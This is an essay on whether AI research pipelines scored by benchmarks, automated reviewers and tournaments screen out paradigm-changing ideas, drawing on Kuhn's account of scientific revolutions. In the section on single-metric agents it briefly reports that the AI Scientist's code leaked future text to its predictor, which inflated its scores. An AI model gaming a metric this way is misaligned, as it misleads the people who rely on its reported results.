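# Do automated research pipelines scored by existing metrics select against paradigm-breaking ideas?

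## Paradigms, incommensurability and the question about automated research

An automated research pipeline is an AI system that carries out several stages of scientific work, from idea to result or finished paper, with little human input. Such a system can produce more ideas than it can pursue, so it needs a scorer that gives each idea a number, which the system uses to keep the idea, drop it or learn from it. The scorer may be a benchmark (a standard test with a measurable target), a language model that grades papers as a peer reviewer would, or a model trained to predict human preferences or later citations. All of these are based on existing science. The worry is that the most valuable ideas, the ones that change what a field counts as a good question or a good answer, score badly under the standards they later replace, so a pipeline would discard them.

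The worry that existing metrics select against paradigm-breaking ideas comes from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, argued that a major change of theory also changes the standards by which scientists judge theories. He was writing about communities of people, so applying his argument to machines extends it and needs checking at each step.

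Isaac Newton's mechanics had a serious fault by the standards of its day. By the later seventeenth century, natural philosophers had rejected Aristotelian explanations, on which a stone falls because its nature drives it towards the centre of the universe. They wanted explanations in terms of small particles of matter, with size, shape, position and motion, that affect one another only by contact. Newton's *Principia* (1687) gave a precise law for the attraction between bodies but no account of its cause. An innate attraction between particles was an "occult quality", the kind of explanation natural philosophers had rejected. According to Kuhn, many people rejected the theory for this reason, and scholars on the Continent did not generally accept it for more than half a century.

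Newton and many of his successors looked for a mechanical cause of gravity and did not find one, but they could not do without the *Principia*. By the middle of the eighteenth century almost everyone treated gravity as innate, and physicists had stopped asking what caused it. Coulomb's law of electrostatic attraction, which came later, had the same form as Newton's law and also lacked a mechanism. The entry *Thomas Kuhn* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody now considered this a fault, and that physicists counted the law's similarity to Newton's equation in its favour.

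Kuhn writes that none of Newton's critics questioned his work because of its limited agreement with observation. He thinks Newton's success in predicting astronomical observations numerically was probably the biggest single reason the theory won. A judge who looked only at predictions would therefore have backed the theory early, even though it did badly on another standard of its time.

### Normal science and how it breaks down

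A paradigm, in Kuhn's narrower sense, is a concrete achievement that a scientific community takes as its model, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions or Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. In the wider sense, it is the whole set of concepts, model solutions, problems and standards that the community shares. The two senses are connected because students learn the standards by working through the model achievements. A model achievement suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also the standard by which scientists measure a proposed solution. If scientists judge new work partly by its likeness to past successes, a scoring model trained on their judgements will probably learn to do the same.

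Normal science is Kuhn's name for solving puzzles inside an accepted paradigm. A failed solution doesn't count against the paradigm, just as a failed chess move doesn't count against the rules of chess. For example, Newton's law of gravity contains a constant whose size Newton did not need to know. For a century nobody built apparatus that could measure it. Henry Cavendish did so in the 1790s, and experimenters have been refining the value ever since. All of this work takes the theory for granted. Kuhn thought such work essential, and it fills most scientists' careers. Raising a score on a fixed benchmark looks a lot like normal science.

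Kuhn argued that normal science, though it does not aim at novelty, is very effective at producing it, because only someone who knows precisely what to expect can notice when something has gone wrong. The more exact the paradigm, the easier it is to detect anomalies, which are violations of expectation. So even a pipeline that did only careful normal science could turn up the anomalies that a later revolution needs, provided that somebody keeps them instead of dismissing them as failed runs.

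Scientists set aside or explain away most anomalies. This is usually sensible, since no theory fits all the facts and a community that gave up its theory at every misfit could never keep one. A crisis begins when troublesome anomalies pile up and scientists lose confidence in the theory. Astronomers working in Ptolemy's system could always remove a given discrepancy by adjusting its compounded circles, but the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy, and a correction in one place tended to produce an error in another. In chemistry, the phlogiston theory held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By the early 1770s, there were nearly as many versions of the theory as there were chemists studying gases.

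A revolution replaces all or part of a paradigm with an incompatible one. It can be small. The discovery of X-rays upset the assumptions of people who worked on cathode ray tubes, while astronomers could simply add the new radiation to their stock of facts. This section uses the general term "reframing" for an idea that changes a field's questions, concepts or standards instead of answering its existing questions better. Reframings vary widely in size on Kuhn's account, and small ones must be much more common than those on the scale of Newton's, which makes it easier to find evidence about them.

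### Incommensurability

Kuhn called the difficulty of judging between paradigms "incommensurability", a term he took from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure: no unit of length, however small, goes a whole number of times into both, because the ratio between them is the square root of two. One can still compare their lengths and see that the diagonal is longer. Kuhn repeatedly insisted that incommensurable theories can be compared too.

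In 1962 he used the word for several things at once. *Incommensurability* (Sankey, 2006) sorts them into differences of method, meaning and perception. The difference of method is that supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as solving them, as Newton and his critics did over the cause of attraction.

Old words also take on new meanings after a revolution. Ptolemy's astronomy classed the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus's did the reverse. Mass is conserved in Newton's physics but convertible with energy in Einstein's. Kuhn argues that the people who called Copernicus mad for saying the Earth moves were not simply wrong, because a fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth".

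Kuhn also argued that a paradigm affects what scientists see. Looking at a swinging weight, an Aristotelian saw a heavy body falling slowly under constraint, while Galileo saw a pendulum. Kuhn cited an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards for very short times and included some impossible ones, such as a black four of hearts. Subjects named these without hesitation as ordinary cards. Even with forty times the exposure that an ordinary card needed, more than a tenth of the impossible cards were still not correctly identified. Kuhn left open whether this was a metaphor for scientific discovery or showed something about the mind that also holds in science.

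He spent the following decades narrowing the idea, partly in reply to critics. Commentators now usually distinguish two theses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* calls taxonomic and methodological incommensurability.

Taxonomic incommensurability is a failure of translation. Every theory sorts its subject matter into kinds, and Kuhn held that two kinds within one theory may not overlap unless one contains the other. For example, no dogs are also cats. After a revolution, the new kinds partly overlap the old ones, so neither vocabulary can simply add the other's terms. "Planets orbit the Sun" makes no sense in Ptolemaic terms, because there the Sun is one of the planets. The failure is local, affecting only clusters of terms that scientists define through one another. A person can also learn both vocabularies without being able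 to translate between them.

Methodological incommensurability is the absence of fixed rules for weighing theories. Kuhn thought that scientists share values across revolutions, and he listed five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for further research. But he held that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice", because reasonable scientists who share these values can still choose different theories. They can disagree about what makes a theory simple, such as having fewer kinds of entity or shorter equations. They can also disagree about how well a theory meets each criterion, since the criteria are imprecise, and about how much weight to give each one when they conflict.

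### Which part bears on scoring

A scorer is an algorithm for choosing, so it has to fill in what Kuhn said no neutral rule could. It needs a list of things to test, a criterion of success for each, and some way of adding them up. A toy case with invented numbers shows how much can hang on the adding up. Let *a* be a theory's predictive accuracy and *m* the quality of the mechanism it offers, each between 0 and 1, and let the score be

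S = w·a + (1 − w)·m,

where *w* is the weight on accuracy. Give Newton a = 0.9 and m = 0. Give Descartes, who explained the planets' motions by whirlpools of matter, a = 0.2 and m = 0.8. Newton's score is then 0.9w and Descartes's is 0.8 − 0.6w, so Newton comes out ahead only if *w* is above roughly 0.53. No observation of the planets fixes *w*. And the formula makes things look easier than they were, because the eighteenth century did more than change a weight. It stopped asking for *m* at all.

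This is why changed problems and standards, the methodological strand, matter most for the question about pipelines. Changed concepts can also cause errors. A grader using an answer key that lists the Sun among the planets would mark a Copernican wrong, and an automated reviewer might read a redefined term in its old sense and judge the proposal to be nonsense. But an author can define the term, and a reviewer can in principle learn it. Explanation doesn't help if the reviewer understands the proposal and marks it down for not answering a question that the proposal gives reasons to drop. Changed perception seems to affect mostly how a system collects and labels its data, before any scoring.

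### Kuhn loss

Revolutions also bring losses. Philosophers use the term "Kuhn loss" for problems that scientists solved or valued under the old paradigm but drop or cannot yet solve under the new one. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. It held that each metal was a different earth combined with phlogiston, which gave metals their common properties. Lavoisier's chemistry, which replaced it, had no such explanation. Kuhn writes that during much of the nineteenth century, chemists did not hold it against a theory if it failed to explain the qualities of compounds. Similarly, many physicists at first rejected James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory because it gave no account of the medium that light waves were supposed to travel through, but later physicists stopped asking for one.

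Later science answered some of the lost questions. Chemists now explain the colours and other qualities of substances with quantum mechanics, and Einstein's general relativity explains gravitational attraction. So the critics who complained of a loss had asked a reasonable question, and a scorer that registers such losses is measuring something real, but the problem is how heavily it counts them.

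Kuhn also held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a replacement paradigm worth adopting must solve most of the anomalies behind the crisis and keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some qualitative explanations. If he was right, Kuhn loss should hurt a new paradigm less on a benchmark that scores numerical predictions than with a reviewer who asks for satisfying explanations.

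That holds for paradigms that have had time to grow, but new ones are usually crude. Lavoisier's first version of the oxygen theory could not account for the many new gases that chemists were finding, as Joseph Priestley, a defender of phlogiston, pointed out. Kuhn thought the sciences would have had very few major revolutions if new paradigms had been judged from the start only on their relative problem-solving ability. Early supporters have to bet on what a theory will do later, whereas a benchmark measures only what an idea does now. A model trained to predict citations does produce a forecast, though it has only past science to learn from.

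### Three different claims about pipelines

People who worry that automated research will miss revolutions may mean any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

The generation claim is that pipelines never propose reframings in the first place. Testing it requires examining the ideas that pipelines produce, including the ones they discard. The absence of reframings from published outputs is weak evidence for the claim, because the scorer may have removed any that were proposed.

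The scoring claim, which is what "select against" strictly describes, is that pipelines do propose reframings but then score them low. Testing it requires comparing how the scorer ranks reframings and conventional ideas of similar eventual worth. Nobody knows the eventual worth of a new idea, so researchers can use historical cases whose outcome is known, or use a proxy for worth and argue about how good it is.

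The recognition claim, that no standard existing at the time could identify a reframing as valuable, is much stronger. It is partly a philosophical thesis about standards, but a single revolution that some standard of its time would have favoured is enough to refute it in its general form.

The remedies differ too. If the generation claim is true, a better scorer won't help, because there are no paradigm-breaking ideas for it to select. If only the scoring claim is true, changing the weights or the tests might be enough. If the recognition claim is true, no scorer will solve the problem, and the remaining option is to keep some ideas regardless of their scores and wait. A scoring problem can also become hard to tell apart from a generation problem. A pipeline that learns from its scores will propose fewer ideas of the kind its scorer marks down, so after enough training it will seem unable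 to generate them.

Newton's case counts against the recognition claim in its general form, since numerical prediction was already a respected standard and it favoured him. It gives the scoring claim some support, because a judge who cared enough about mechanism would have scored his theory low. It has no bearing on the generation claim, because somebody had already thought of the idea.

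## What automated research pipelines are scored on

Whether scoring selects against paradigm-breaking ideas depends on what the scorers compare an idea with, and a working pipeline usually has several scorers in sequence. An idea that changes a field's standards might pass one easily and fail the next. Small disadvantages also multiply, so if such an idea is 80% as likely as a conventional one to pass each of five checks, it is only about a third as likely to pass all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

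### The AI Scientist, from idea to paper

The AI Scientist is a pipeline for machine-learning research from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several academic partners. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One starts from a working program that a person supplies, and the other writes its own. In both, language models propose ideas, write and run the code, write the paper and review it.

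The model that generates the ideas also gives them their first scores. In the version with a supplied program, it rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It is prompted to propose ideas it can feasibly investigate with the code provided, and told that it will get no other data or resources. An idea that requires a new kind of measurement should therefore get an accurately low feasibility score.

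The model then checks the idea against the literature. It searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, for up to ten rounds, and sees the abstracts of the top ten results each time. Its instructions are to be a "harsh critic for novelty" and to reject the idea if a paper overlaps with it significantly. An idea therefore counts as novel if the search finds nothing much like it. Most reframings should pass, since the check penalises repetition and not strangeness, but one whose central claim is old might not. Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre some eighteen centuries before Copernicus did, so a check like this could have rejected Copernicus's proposal as already published.

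The version that writes its own program runs experiments in four stages. It gets something basic working, tunes the settings, carries out the main research plan, and then removes or varies components to see which ones matter. Within each stage it builds a tree of attempts, each of which can run for at most an hour. The system labels an attempt "buggy" if it crashes or if a model that can read images rejects its plots, for instance because one looks misleading. Another model chooses which of the remaining attempts to develop, based on their performance figures, how training progressed and the quality of their plots. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising attempt, and the next stage builds only on that one.

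Anomalies seem most at risk here, because they can look like bugs. Yamada and colleagues write that expert researchers have the "taste" to tell a bug from a groundbreaking discovery. After watching their system work, they think it lacks that taste.

Before the main research plan can start, the code has to beat a baseline (a simpler method used for comparison) on metrics that the language model defines just after generating the idea. This check is the pipeline's clearest opportunity to introduce a new standard, because the metrics can be tailored to the idea. The risk is that the model may define metrics that are too easy.

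When Yamada and colleagues tested the system on real peer reviewers, people did much of the filtering. Two of the three submitted papers came from a pool of 25 ideas, and the third from a pool of 136. The team kept ideas that suited the venue and that current language models could realistically carry out, then dropped experiments with faulty code and papers with formatting errors. For the paper that did best, they kept one of eight experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups. They point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many worse ones. That is fair, but their criteria did not include how much an idea would matter if it worked.

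### An automated reviewer

The last scorer in the AI Scientist is its Automated Reviewer, which uses OpenAI's language model o4-mini to review the finished paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It scores soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The system generates five reviews with the same prompt, and o4-mini then merges them in the role of the conference official who makes the decision.

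To validate the reviewer, the team compared its decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ICLR's accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of ICLR's rejected papers that it also rejected. Guessing would score 50%. The reviewer scored 69% on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The human figure, also 66%, comes from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Of the 206 papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only 99.

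The totals are similar, but the Automated Reviewer and human reviewers make very different errors. On the earlier papers, the Automated Reviewer rejected 17% of those that the conference had accepted, while the comparable figure for human reviewers is 52%. It also accepted 45% of those that the conference had rejected, against 17% for human reviewers. This leniency is the better fault for unusual ideas, because an idea that is accepted can still be tested. But small changes to the prompt or model can remove it. In a smaller trial, adding an instruction to reject when uncertain raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%, while balanced accuracy hardly changed. With GPT-4o in place of o4-mini, wrongful rejections reached 88%.

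The definition of a correct decision matters more than any of these numbers. The validation scores the automated reviewer as correct when it agrees with the committee, even if both rejected a paper that later changed its field. Agreement with committees therefore can't show whether a reviewer recognises such papers. Merging five reviews doesn't help, because it averages out random differences between runs but leaves any consistent preference of the model in place. The accepted ICLR papers were also final versions, while the rejected ones were original submissions, so some of the reviewer's accuracy may come from differences in polish.

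The Automated Reviewer grades finished papers, so it doesn't choose between ideas directly. But the team used its grades to compare versions of the system, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version also selects for papers that the reviewer grades highly. Other developers use similar review forms. *EvoSci* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system, reports grades from reviewer models whose prompts follow the ICLR and NeurIPS templates.

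The three papers went to a 2025 ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", whose theme was the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the latter.

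The successful paper tested an extra penalty in the training of a neural network, meant to help it handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the penalty didn't help. (Yamada and colleagues also found a flaw in the code that meant about 57% of the test data had appeared in the training data.) At a venue focused on better performance, the negative result would have counted against the paper. At this workshop it counted in the paper's favour, because the organisers had asked for such results. The Automated Reviewer's standard could be changed just as easily. With its usual conference prompt, it scored all three papers below the bar, but after the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, it scored the successful one above. So people can change the standard by rewriting a prompt, provided they know which standard to ask for, but with a reframing they usually won't know that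 until later.

### Ranking by tournament

Google's Co-Scientist produces hypotheses and plans for experiments, mostly in biomedicine, and people do the laboratory work. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a team of agents, each a copy of Google's Gemini model with its own job. After a scientist states a research goal, the Generation agent proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a scientific debate, and the Reflection agent checks them with the help of web search. The Ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in simulated debates. The Evolution agent refines hypotheses, and the tournament results feed back into the next round of proposals.

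The tournament keeps Elo ratings, which chess players use. In the standard form of the method, a hypothesis with rating R_A that meets one with rating R_B has an expected score of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After a match, hypothesis A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E_A is A's expected score, and K scales the change. With K = 32, if two hypotheses are both rated 1200, the winner moves to 1216 and the loser to 1184. A hypothesis rated 1200 that beats one rated 1400 gains about 24 points, because its expected score was only 0.24.

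*EvoScientist* (2026) describes another system that ranks ideas this way, and explains that pairwise comparison can produce a stable ranking from noisy judgements without calibrated absolute scores. This helps with noise but doesn't correct bias. Suppose the judge prefers a conventional hypothesis to an equally good reframing in 60% of their matches. Their ratings will then settle around 70 points apart, since 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4) ≈ 70. More matches make the estimate of this gap more precise but don't shrink it. A pipeline that kept only the top few ideas could exclude nearly all the reframings, even though its judge had preferred them 40% of the time.

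Co-Scientist decides matches between hypotheses on criteria that by default include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. Its developers, Gottweis and colleagues, found that across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones. They acknowledge that the system assigns these ratings itself and that they aren't checked against any independent ground truth. The rise mainly shows that later hypotheses are more likely to win the system's own debates.

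The team also asked biomedical experts to judge the output on 11 goals. The experts rated Co-Scientist above three ordinary language models, giving it averages of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The team defined a novel hypothesis as one that, to the experts' knowledge, nobody had published in any form, and told them to rank minor modifications of existing proposals lower. It defined high impact as addressing significant open questions in the field. A hypothesis would probably not have earned a higher impact score by giving reasons to drop one of those questions.

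One success illustrates the kind of novelty that results. Co-Scientist suggested KIRA6, a compound that blocks the protein IRE1α, as a treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia. Researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in this disease, though not with KIRA6, and the system rated its own hypothesis moderately novel. In the laboratory, KIRA6 halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while a non-leukaemic control line needed 180 nanomolar. Two other leukaemia lines needed far more than the control did. This is promising normal science. In another test, the question again came from people. Microbiologists asked how certain mobile stretches of DNA spread between bacterial species, and the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer they had found but not yet published.

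### Agents that follow a single number

The simplest way to score a pipeline is with a single measurement. Autoresearch (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is an agent that edits a model's training code and keeps a change only if it lowers the model's validation error, which is its error on data held back from training.

This rule rejects ideas that start badly, even if they would do better later. Suppose the current code has an error of 1.00, and a different design starts at 1.02 but would reach 0.95 after three rounds of adjustment. The agent drops the design at 1.02 and never makes the adjustments. Lavoisier's early oxygen theory was in a similar position. Some systems, such as AlphaEvolve, also keep programs that score worse, which makes them less likely to lose such ideas.

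In another respect, a single metric is the least conservative way to score research. It can't penalize an idea for odd vocabulary or for lacking an explanation that reviewers expect. A bizarre change that lowers the error scores better immediately, much as Newton's mechanics would have if judged on astronomical predictions alone. But a single metric can't reward a new question, because the agent has no legitimate way to change what is measured. It can still do so illegitimately. In some language-modelling experiments, the AI Scientist's code leaked information about upcoming text to the model that was supposed to predict it, which made the scores misleadingly good.

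A pipeline can also carry its scores from one project to the next. The agent that proposes ideas in *EvoScientist* has a memory of directions that proved feasible or failed, and it looks up the most similar entries when it gets a new goal. This keeps it from repeating mistakes, but a good reframing that fails in its first rough version is also recorded as a failure, and later projects on similar topics start from that record.

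### Instructions to be novel

The designers of these systems can answer the charge of conservatism by pointing out that they explicitly ask for novelty. Tang and Yang (2026) ran five set-ups and tabulated the instructions about novelty in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*.

| Set-up | How it develops an idea | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | One request, no revision | "propose one novel research idea grounded in the literature" |
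| AI Scientist | Criticises and revises its own idea | "make sure they are novel" |
| ResearchAgent | Plans problem, method and experiment in turn, with scores in between | "promising, new, and key scientific problems" |
| Agent Laboratory | Agents with different roles discuss the proposal | "very innovative and unlike anything seen before" |
| Co-Scientist, as Tang and Yang ran it | Tournament | "rank hypotheses by novelty, significance, feasibility, and testability" |

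ResearchAgent stands out because its instruction asks for new problems and its scoring includes originality, so a new question could earn marks for originality. The AI Scientist's fuller prompt also suggests investigations that "challenge existing assumptions", but it requires that an academic lab could afford the work and that the resulting paper be publishable at a top machine-learning conference. Any challenge to the field's assumptions therefore has to be one that the field's current reviewers would accept.

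Novelty is also only one of the criteria. In a hypothetical example that weights the four criteria in the last row of the table equally, a reframing that scores 10 for novelty, 6 for significance and 3 each for feasibility and testability averages 5.5, while a routine idea that scores 4, 6, 9 and 9 averages 7. Asking a model for novelty changes what it writes, but Tang and Yang found that the ideas still stayed close to the papers the model started from.

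Some researchers class some automated research systems as aiming beyond puzzle-solving. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 59 systems and related artifacts using Kuhn's categories. It places tools that screen literature, design molecules or carry out protocols under puzzle-solving, and automated reviewers and novelty checkers under the evaluation of anomalies. It places the AI Scientist, Co-Scientist and ResearchAgent under "paradigm-shift exploration", along with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for computer programs that score well on a given problem.

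Placing FunSearch and Co-Scientist in that last group looks too generous. Liang and colleagues reserve it for open-ended search in which the goals and the criteria of success are not fully settled. But a fixed evaluator scores FunSearch's output, and a scientist sets Co-Scientist's goal, so both systems work on something close to what Kuhn meant by a puzzle. Liang and colleagues also sort systems by what they are for, not by what they have achieved, and caution that novelty, plausibility or success on a benchmark doesn't establish that a system supports durable reframing. The AI Scientist's own developers think it does well within "the existing scientific playbook" but shows no hint yet of being able to write a new one.

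## The argument from incommensurability to biased selection

Kuhn's claim that revolutions change standards isn't enough to show that pipelines select against reframings. The argument also needs some claims about scorers. Written out in full, it goes:

1. Developers build scorers from past standards, meaning what earlier scientists measured, published, cited or preferred.
2. A reframing changes some of those standards.
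3. So a scorer rates a reframing below a conventional idea that will turn out to be worth as much.
4. A pipeline generates far more ideas than it can pursue, and drops nearly all of those with low scores.
5. So the pipeline drops nearly all reframings, including the best ones.

Step 3 doesn't follow as it stands. A change of standards lowers an idea's score only if the scorer tests the standard that changed and the idea does badly on it. Step 5 doesn't follow either, because whether reframings pass a strict cutoff depends on their highest scores, which their average alone doesn't determine.

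The qualifier "worth as much" is also necessary because most ideas that contradict an established theory are wrong, and a scorer is usually right to rate them low. The complaint is that it also rates the good ones low.

### Recent versions

Three works from 2026 make versions of this argument, though none measures whether a scorer marks reframings down. Djajadikerta (2026) makes it most directly, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. He fears "hypernormal science", in which researchers get better at prediction within current models while losing the capacity to ask new kinds of question. He argues that a pipeline has to judge its own ideas, and that its only proxy for a good idea is consistency with existing science. In practice this means passing simulated peer review, agreeing with established results and looking like a plausible contribution. He expects a real reframing to score poorly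 on all three. His list doesn't cover agents such as Autoresearch, which keep whatever lowers a measured error, however implausible it looks.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, put more weight on what models learn before they score anything. Journals favour conclusions, positive results and ideas that fit prevailing theory, so a model trained on them absorbs the field's consensus as its prior (its starting estimate of what is likely to be true). They think this prior biases the model against ideas far from the consensus.

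Bisht and colleagues also object to fixed rewards, because what should be rewarded changes during an investigation. In their example, a candidate solid electrolyte (a battery material that conducts ions) performs much worse in the laboratory than in simulation. A system rewarded for agreement between the two might discard the candidate, even though the mismatch could have revealed a fault in the simulation. They limit their argument to the natural sciences. In mathematics, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs) accepts a proof or lists its errors within seconds, whatever the consensus is.

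Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, is more tentative. He considers it an open question whether AI can make conceptual leaps. He sees a risk that incremental results will flood research and paradigm shifts will become rarer, because the systems that drive research operate within existing frameworks. But he also lists as an advantage of AI its freedom from the confirmation biases that lead whole communities to miss promising directions. He later warns that the agents in a closed pipeline share training data and "systematic blind spots". This warning seems better founded than the claimed advantage, since a model trained on a community's papers will probably pick up the biases in them.

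### What scorers take from the past

Step 1 is plausible for scorers that learn from scientists' judgements. Kuhn modelled how scientists acquire a paradigm as a computer program that learns categories from labelled examples. *Propaganda is all you need* (2024) points out that this looks much like modern AI.

Benchmarks also depend on what people in the past chose to record. In the mid-nineteenth century William Farr, who thought that foul air caused cholera, found that cholera deaths in London fell with height above the Thames. Djajadikerta points out that a model trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts the next outbreak would hit, but could not have discovered a waterborne microbe, because the records had no variable for one. This is a good objection to relying on old data, but it doesn't quite support step 3. Low districts were also closer to the contaminated river,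 so a theory of bad water would have fitted Farr's records about as well as his own theory did. A benchmark built on old categories can therefore fail to reward a reframing without penalising it.

A prior against unusual ideas is also less final than it sounds. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a theory after a result are

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result under the new theory ÷ its probability under the old one).

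Suppose that a model assigns a new theory odds of one to a million. A result that is a thousand times more likely under the new theory raises the odds to one to a thousand, and a second, independent result of the same strength makes them even. But pipelines usually score an idea before they run its experiment, so an idea that starts at those odds is never tested.

Evidence cannot raise the probability of a theory whose prior is exactly zero, and a theory that a model cannot express effectively has a prior of zero. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) likens Kuhn's normal science to learning within a statistical model, and his revolutions to checking whether the model should be expanded or discarded. Most scorers learn within a model but do not check it in this way.

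But developers train large language models on other disciplines, discarded theories and the history of science, as well as on a field's current journals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn later held that incommensurability also separates neighbouring specialties of the same period. Like a bilingual person, a model trained on all these specialties' vocabularies might be able to judge by several standards. Which standard it applies then depends on its later training and the prompt.

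Some criteria don't belong to any one paradigm. The minimum description length principle, which Djajadikerta discusses as a way to reward simplicity, scores a theory H on data D by

L(H) + L(D | H),

the length of the theory plus the length of the data once the theory has helped to compress them. Shorter is better. Someone still has to choose the data and the language for writing the theory, and a new concept needs a long definition in the old vocabulary. Djajadikerta adds that simplicity isn't enough anyway. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, was simple, matched what physicists knew and was wrong.

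### What a reframing changes

Step 2 doesn't specify how much of a field changes along with a standard. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) offers a formal measure. It starts from Margaret Boden's three types of creativity. Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas, exploratory creativity searches an existing space of ideas, and transformational creativity changes that space.

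They represent a field as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is a constraint on what counts as an acceptable contribution, and an arrow from u to v means that u depends on v. Points that depend on nothing are axioms, and the others are rules. The transformative potential of a point is the number of points that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

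Schapiro and colleagues prove that the point with the greatest potential is always an axiom. The rule with the most dependents, R, depends on some point u because it is a rule. The dependents of u include R and everything that depends on R, so u has at least one more dependent than R. No rule has more dependents than R, so u must be an axiom.

This follows almost immediately from the definitions, but a rule can still have more potential than an axiom if, for example, the rule has twenty dependents and the axiom has two. The measure counts what a change might disturb, not whether the change is an improvement. Schapiro and colleagues think their theory may suit formal subjects such as mathematics best. Still, treating transformation as a matter of degree seems right, since historical case studies have made Kuhn's sharp line between normal and revolutionary science hard to defend.

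The graph helps predict how a consistency check will treat a reframing. Suppose twelve rules depend on one axiom and two depend on a particular rule. Changing that rule can conflict with at most three accepted statements (the rule and its two dependents), while changing the axiom can conflict with thirteen. A reviewer who deducts a mark for each conflict could penalise the axiom change about four times as heavily, although each proposal makes only one basic change.

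A benchmark of measurements may treat the same reframing quite differently. In Newtonian physics, the momentum of a body with mass m and speed v is mv. Relativity gave up absolute time, and the formula became

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two formulas differ by about five parts in a billion. A benchmark of ordinary measurements would score them equally, even though an axiom of physics had changed. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the relativistic value is more than twice the Newtonian one, and a benchmark that included such speeds would favour relativity outright. So step 3 is much more plausible for scorers that compare an idea with accepted statements than for scorers that compare its predictions with measurements.

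### Comparing incommensurable rivals

As Kuhn insisted, scientists can still compare incommensurable theories. For example, astronomers can directly compare where Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems predict a planet will appear. Scientists also keep the five values that Kuhn listed in 1977 through revolutions. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011) quotes Kuhn agreeing with the traditional view that such criteria "play a vital role" when scientists choose between an established theory and an upstart.

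A new theory can do well on some of these values from the start, such as accuracy, scope or simplicity. Consistency is the most likely to count against a reframing, because it includes consistency with other accepted theories. Fruitfulness may be the best reason to back a new theory, but it concerns results that nobody has yet. A scorer that mainly rates plausibility gives most of its weight to consistency.

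Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, draw partly on Kuhn's values to propose norms for scientific AI. They object to systems that optimise for conference acceptance, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One of their norms, coherence, requires new findings to fit established understanding "or explicitly identify tensions". The second option matters for reframings because a reviewer prompted with this norm would mark down a conflict the author had overlooked, but not one the author had pointed out and defended.

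Kuhn also saw an advantage in having no fixed rule for weighing the values. In a postscript to *Structure*, he suggested that leaving the weighing to individuals may be a community's way of distributing risk. In the earlier toy comparison, Newton came out ahead of Descartes only if the weight on accuracy was above roughly 0.53. If the weights of a community's members are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 47% of them back Newton and the rest back Descartes, so both theories get developed. A single scorer with a weight of 0.5, the community's average, picks Descartes every time. This difference between pipelines and people may be more serious than any bias in the standards themselves.

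Paul Feyerabend, who popularised incommensurability at the same time as Kuhn, defined it more strictly. He called two theories incommensurable when their basic concepts differ so much that neither theory follows from the other and their predictions cannot logically contradict each other. He still held that such theories can be put to a crucial experiment.

His example, which he took from the physicist David Bohm, was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a fluid. Scientists already knew about it, but it didn't count as evidence against classical thermodynamics, which describes heat without reference to molecules. Then Einstein used the kinetic theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules, to predict that the average squared distance a particle travels should grow in proportion to time, so in four times the time it typically drifts twice as far. Jean Perrin's experiments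 confirmed the prediction. On Feyerabend's model, a success like this supports the new theory and undermines the old one, even if the two sides have no neutral language for describing the phenomenon, because the old theory can't explain it at all.

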